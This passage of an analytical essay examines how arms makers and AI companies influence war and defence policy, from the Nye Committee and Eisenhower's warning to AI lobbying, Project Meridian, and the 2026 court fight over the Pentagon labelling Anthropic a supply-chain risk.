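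If fighting cost each side 5 instead of 2, the leader would settle for 2.5 and the other country would offer up to 5. So when a leader is biased, lowering the cost of war for both sides can lead them to fight when they would otherwise have made a deal, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is.

Voters may not want an unbiased leader, because one who is a little too willing to fight can extract concessions. In Jackson and Morelli's model, at least one of two rival countries chooses such a leader. War can follow if voters choose before they know how strong the rival will be.

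AI-enabled forces could increase bias without making war any better for the country. Suppose deaths account for 20 of the original cost of 60 and spending for the other 40. The leader bears 9 percent of the cost of deaths, because voters blame the leader for them, but only 3 percent of the spending, because the government borrows most of it. The leader's total cost is then 3. If machines cut the cost of deaths to 5 but raise spending to 55, the country still loses 60, but the leader's cost falls to 2.1 and bias rises from 2 to almost 2.9.

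These percentages are invented, but there is evidence that politicians respond to personal risk. *No Kin In The Game*, a study of the US Congress during twentieth-century wars, found that members with sons of draft age were at least 10 percent less likely to vote for conscription than members with daughters of that age. A war fought by machines would remove this restraint. But spending and fuel prices can also hurt a leader, as the unpopularity of the Iran war suggests.

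Ties to arms companies add to the leader's gains from war, but they give him a stronger reason to arm than to fight. If the companies keep a tenth of the 40 spent on the war as profit and the leader's associates own a quarter of the companies, the associates receive 1. A leader who values their profit as much as his own then gains 6 from the war instead of 5. But he would get the same 1 from spending 40 on weapons in peacetime, with much less risk of losing office.

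### The Nye Committee and Eisenhower's warning

The best-known attempt to prove that arms makers cause wars was a US Senate investigation led by Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota. Between 1934 and 1936 his committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family, whose company had made explosives for the Allies in the First World War.

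The committee found that arms companies had bribed foreign officials and that the American submarine builder Electric Boat had divided the world market with its British rival Vickers. Before the United States entered the war, American banks had lent about $2.3 billion to the Allies but only $27 million to Germany. Many Americans concluded that bankers and arms makers had pushed the country into war to protect their money.

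Banks with large loans to Britain had a motive to want an Allied victory, but the committee did not show that they changed President Wilson's decision to enter the war. German submarines were sinking American ships, which gave him a separate reason. The inquiry ended soon after Nye accused Wilson of hiding information from Congress, which outraged Democrats. It did help build support for laws that restricted arms sales to countries at war, so the industry lost at least one important policy fight.

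In his farewell address of January 17, 1961, President Eisenhower warned of the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of the military-industrial complex, by which he meant a large permanent military combined with a large arms industry. Eisenhower, a former general, thought the country needed both. If a missile factory employs thousands of people in one district, the district's member of Congress will probably vote for missiles without being bribed or lobbied. Because this influence doesn't require a conspiracy, Eisenhower's claim is more plausible than Nye's, but it is harder to test because such influence leaves few documents. In a less famous passage, Eisenhower also worried that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite."

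### How AI companies seek influence

AI companies have spent fairly little on lobbying compared with the arms industry, but their spending has grown fast. From 2023 to 2024, OpenAI's reported federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Lockheed Martin usually reports more than $10 million a year. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Most of this money probably has little to do with war, because the companies also care about copyright, energy and state laws.

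Small sums can still influence policy when nobody is paying to lobby for the other side. The Iran war had cost the Pentagon about $140 per American by mid-October, and a handful of manufacturers may share about $2.9 billion in profit from replacing the munitions. The manufacturers can afford lobbyists, but $140 is too little to make hiring one worthwhile for an individual taxpayer.

People also move between government and industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that in 2019, 14 large defence contractors employed about 1,700 people who had recently been senior or purchasing officials at the Pentagon. AI companies have begun to recruit former officials too. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In 2025 the Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in its reserve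 so that they could advise it on technology. The armed forces need this expertise, but an official who hopes to work for a company later may be reluctant to upset it.

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study. They have 120 days to identify the weapons and technologies that American forces will need over the next 10 to 20 years. El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026) reports that SpaceX had already won more than $8 billion in defence contracts that year, mostly to build and launch military satellites.

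Three watchdog groups have sued to stop the project. They say in their complaint that 19 of the panel's 21 members come from the private sector, according to El Cronista. They also argue that more than a dozen members besides Musk and Luckey have a financial interest in the panel's advice, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*. A 1972 law requires federal advisory panels to have balanced membership and, in most cases, to meet in public. The Pentagon replies that MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, is responsible for the conclusions and that safeguards against conflicts of interest apply. On November 23 a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records and called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public," according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely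 Opaque'* (2026). She has not yet ruled on whether the panel is legal.

If the panel recommends more drones and satellites, it may do so because American forces need them, but outsiders will have no good way to tell that advice from a sales pitch.

Companies also cite rivalry with China to argue for policies that suit their business. In 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to shield AI developers from state laws and to let them train models on copyrighted work, warning that China would otherwise catch up. Nvidia says that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, says that withholding chips from China protects America's lead. The two arguments about chips support opposite policies, but self-interest doesn't make any of these companies' arguments wrong.

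*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that industry interests have distorted American rules on AI exports. The rules restrict chips and models according to computing power, although officials have never decided what kind of weaponised AI they want to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a broad framework of controls. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework. It cited the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy, but did not show that the danger had decreased. That December the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

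Gupta and Reddie also think such rules favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork, and fail to cover real weapons. For example, Ukraine's forces run small targeting models on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Gupta and Reddie's account is consistent with industry influence, but it relies on the reasons officials gave rather than evidence of what companies did in private. Chip makers also don't always get the rules they want, since the administration tightened them again in November 2026.

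### The case that governments lead

Much of this evidence also fits the opposite view, that governments decide what they want and companies adapt. The Pentagon started Project Maven and continued it after Google left. Congress refused most of the money for drones in 2026, although Anduril and its competitors would have benefited. Even the Nye Committee found that the US Army and Navy had helped American companies sell weapons abroad.

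The two views answer somewhat different questions. A government may decide for its own reasons that it needs thousands of drones, while companies influence which drones it buys and how many. A case where the government and companies wanted different things can help show which side is stronger.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes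 what happened next.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that a ban on unlawful uses would not be enough, because AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

The government mainly objected that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the military called in real time, which he thought would give the company a role in operational decisions. He also feared that it might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that operations become uncertain when a supplier reserves control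 over lawful uses. Commanders do need to know in advance what a tool will do, but a written ban on two uses is easier to plan around than a supplier who decides case by case.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. The act lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March.

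Anthropic stood to lose far more than its Pentagon contract. The company gave the courts evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as other customers cancelled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had power over a mostly civilian company because it could scare off that company's other customers.

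OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected similar principles, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI allowed the Pentagon to use its technology for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to enforce the principles. Amodei told his staff these safeguards were "safety theater," though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The practical difference between the two companies' positions depends on contract language and on how the Pentagon interprets the law.

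The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which disagreed.

| | California, August 27 | Washington, D.C., September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
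| Did the Pentagon punish it for its public statements? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation and the wider boycott were illegal | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude once the military installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had just threatened to declare Claude essential, and Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

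The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The courts could disagree about the label because they applied different laws, but their disagreement about punishment was about the facts. Lin thought the Pentagon was making an example of a critic, while the majority in Washington thought it had acted over a contract dispute, since it had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of public advocacy on AI safety.

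Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the ruling would let the government use the label against any contractor that enforces lawful limits it dislikes. National Law Review adds that the label could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

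Two days after the government's filing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two described in Lin's ruling. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

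The dispute shows that the government can override a supplier's objections even when the supplier doesn't change its mind. Anthropic kept its limits and went public in November at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. A company like Anduril, which sells almost only to armed forces, could not have survived the same treatment. But Anthropic's refusal did little to keep AI out of the military, because eight other companies agreed to the Pentagon's terms. One company's limits slow an arms competition only if its product is hard to replace or its competitors insist on the same limits. Some employees of OpenAI and Google wanted their companies to do so, and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

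### Military-civil fusion in China

China's government has tried to prevent this kind of conflict. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, it encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, laboratories and staff. Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in the 2010s and became head of a new commission to oversee it in 2017. A law passed the same year requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

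The policy is less complete than its name suggests. China needed it partly because state-owned arms makers had long dominated military contracts. Private companies have since won more of this work. A study of Chinese military purchases from 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies. These companies may sell willingly, for the same reasons American ones do. We can't tell how many would refuse if they could, because a Chinese company has little chance of winning a public dispute with the army.

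Military-civil fusion can also lose Chinese firms customers abroad. The Pentagon has put Tencent and the drone maker DJI on a list of companies that it says work with China's military, which can scare off foreign customers much as the label on Anthropic can.

The Pentagon pursues part of the same goal through purchasing. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" in every AI contract. In this case, however, Anthropic could refuse, sue the government and win in one court, while investors kept funding it.

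### Whether ethics or contract terms keep companies away

Most AI companies saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), which surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at these companies. It concluded that ethical objections like Anthropic's were not the main thing keeping companies out of military work. The Pentagon's contract rules were among the biggest obstacles, because companies wanted quick, flexible agreements that they could negotiate and revise as the software improved, while the Pentagon tended to offer slow procedures and fixed requirements.

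Bowne was a military lawyer when he did this research, and companies that strongly oppose military work may have been less willing to talk to him. He also finished before the Pentagon began insisting on "any lawful use." But a survey of 160 American AI professionals, which the Georgetown centre published in 2020, had similar results. Only about a quarter viewed working with the Pentagon negatively, though many were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than battlefield ones.

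Employees' objections also seem to have less influence than they did. Protests by employees led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but in 2026 Google signed the Pentagon's new agreement even though some of its staff had publicly backed Anthropic.

Faster purchasing would probably bring in more of the companies that Bowne studied, but it would not have kept Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic had already spent 18 months getting a top-secret clearance and had been selling to the military for more than a year. It also rejected a contract term over an ethical question that better paperwork could not settle.
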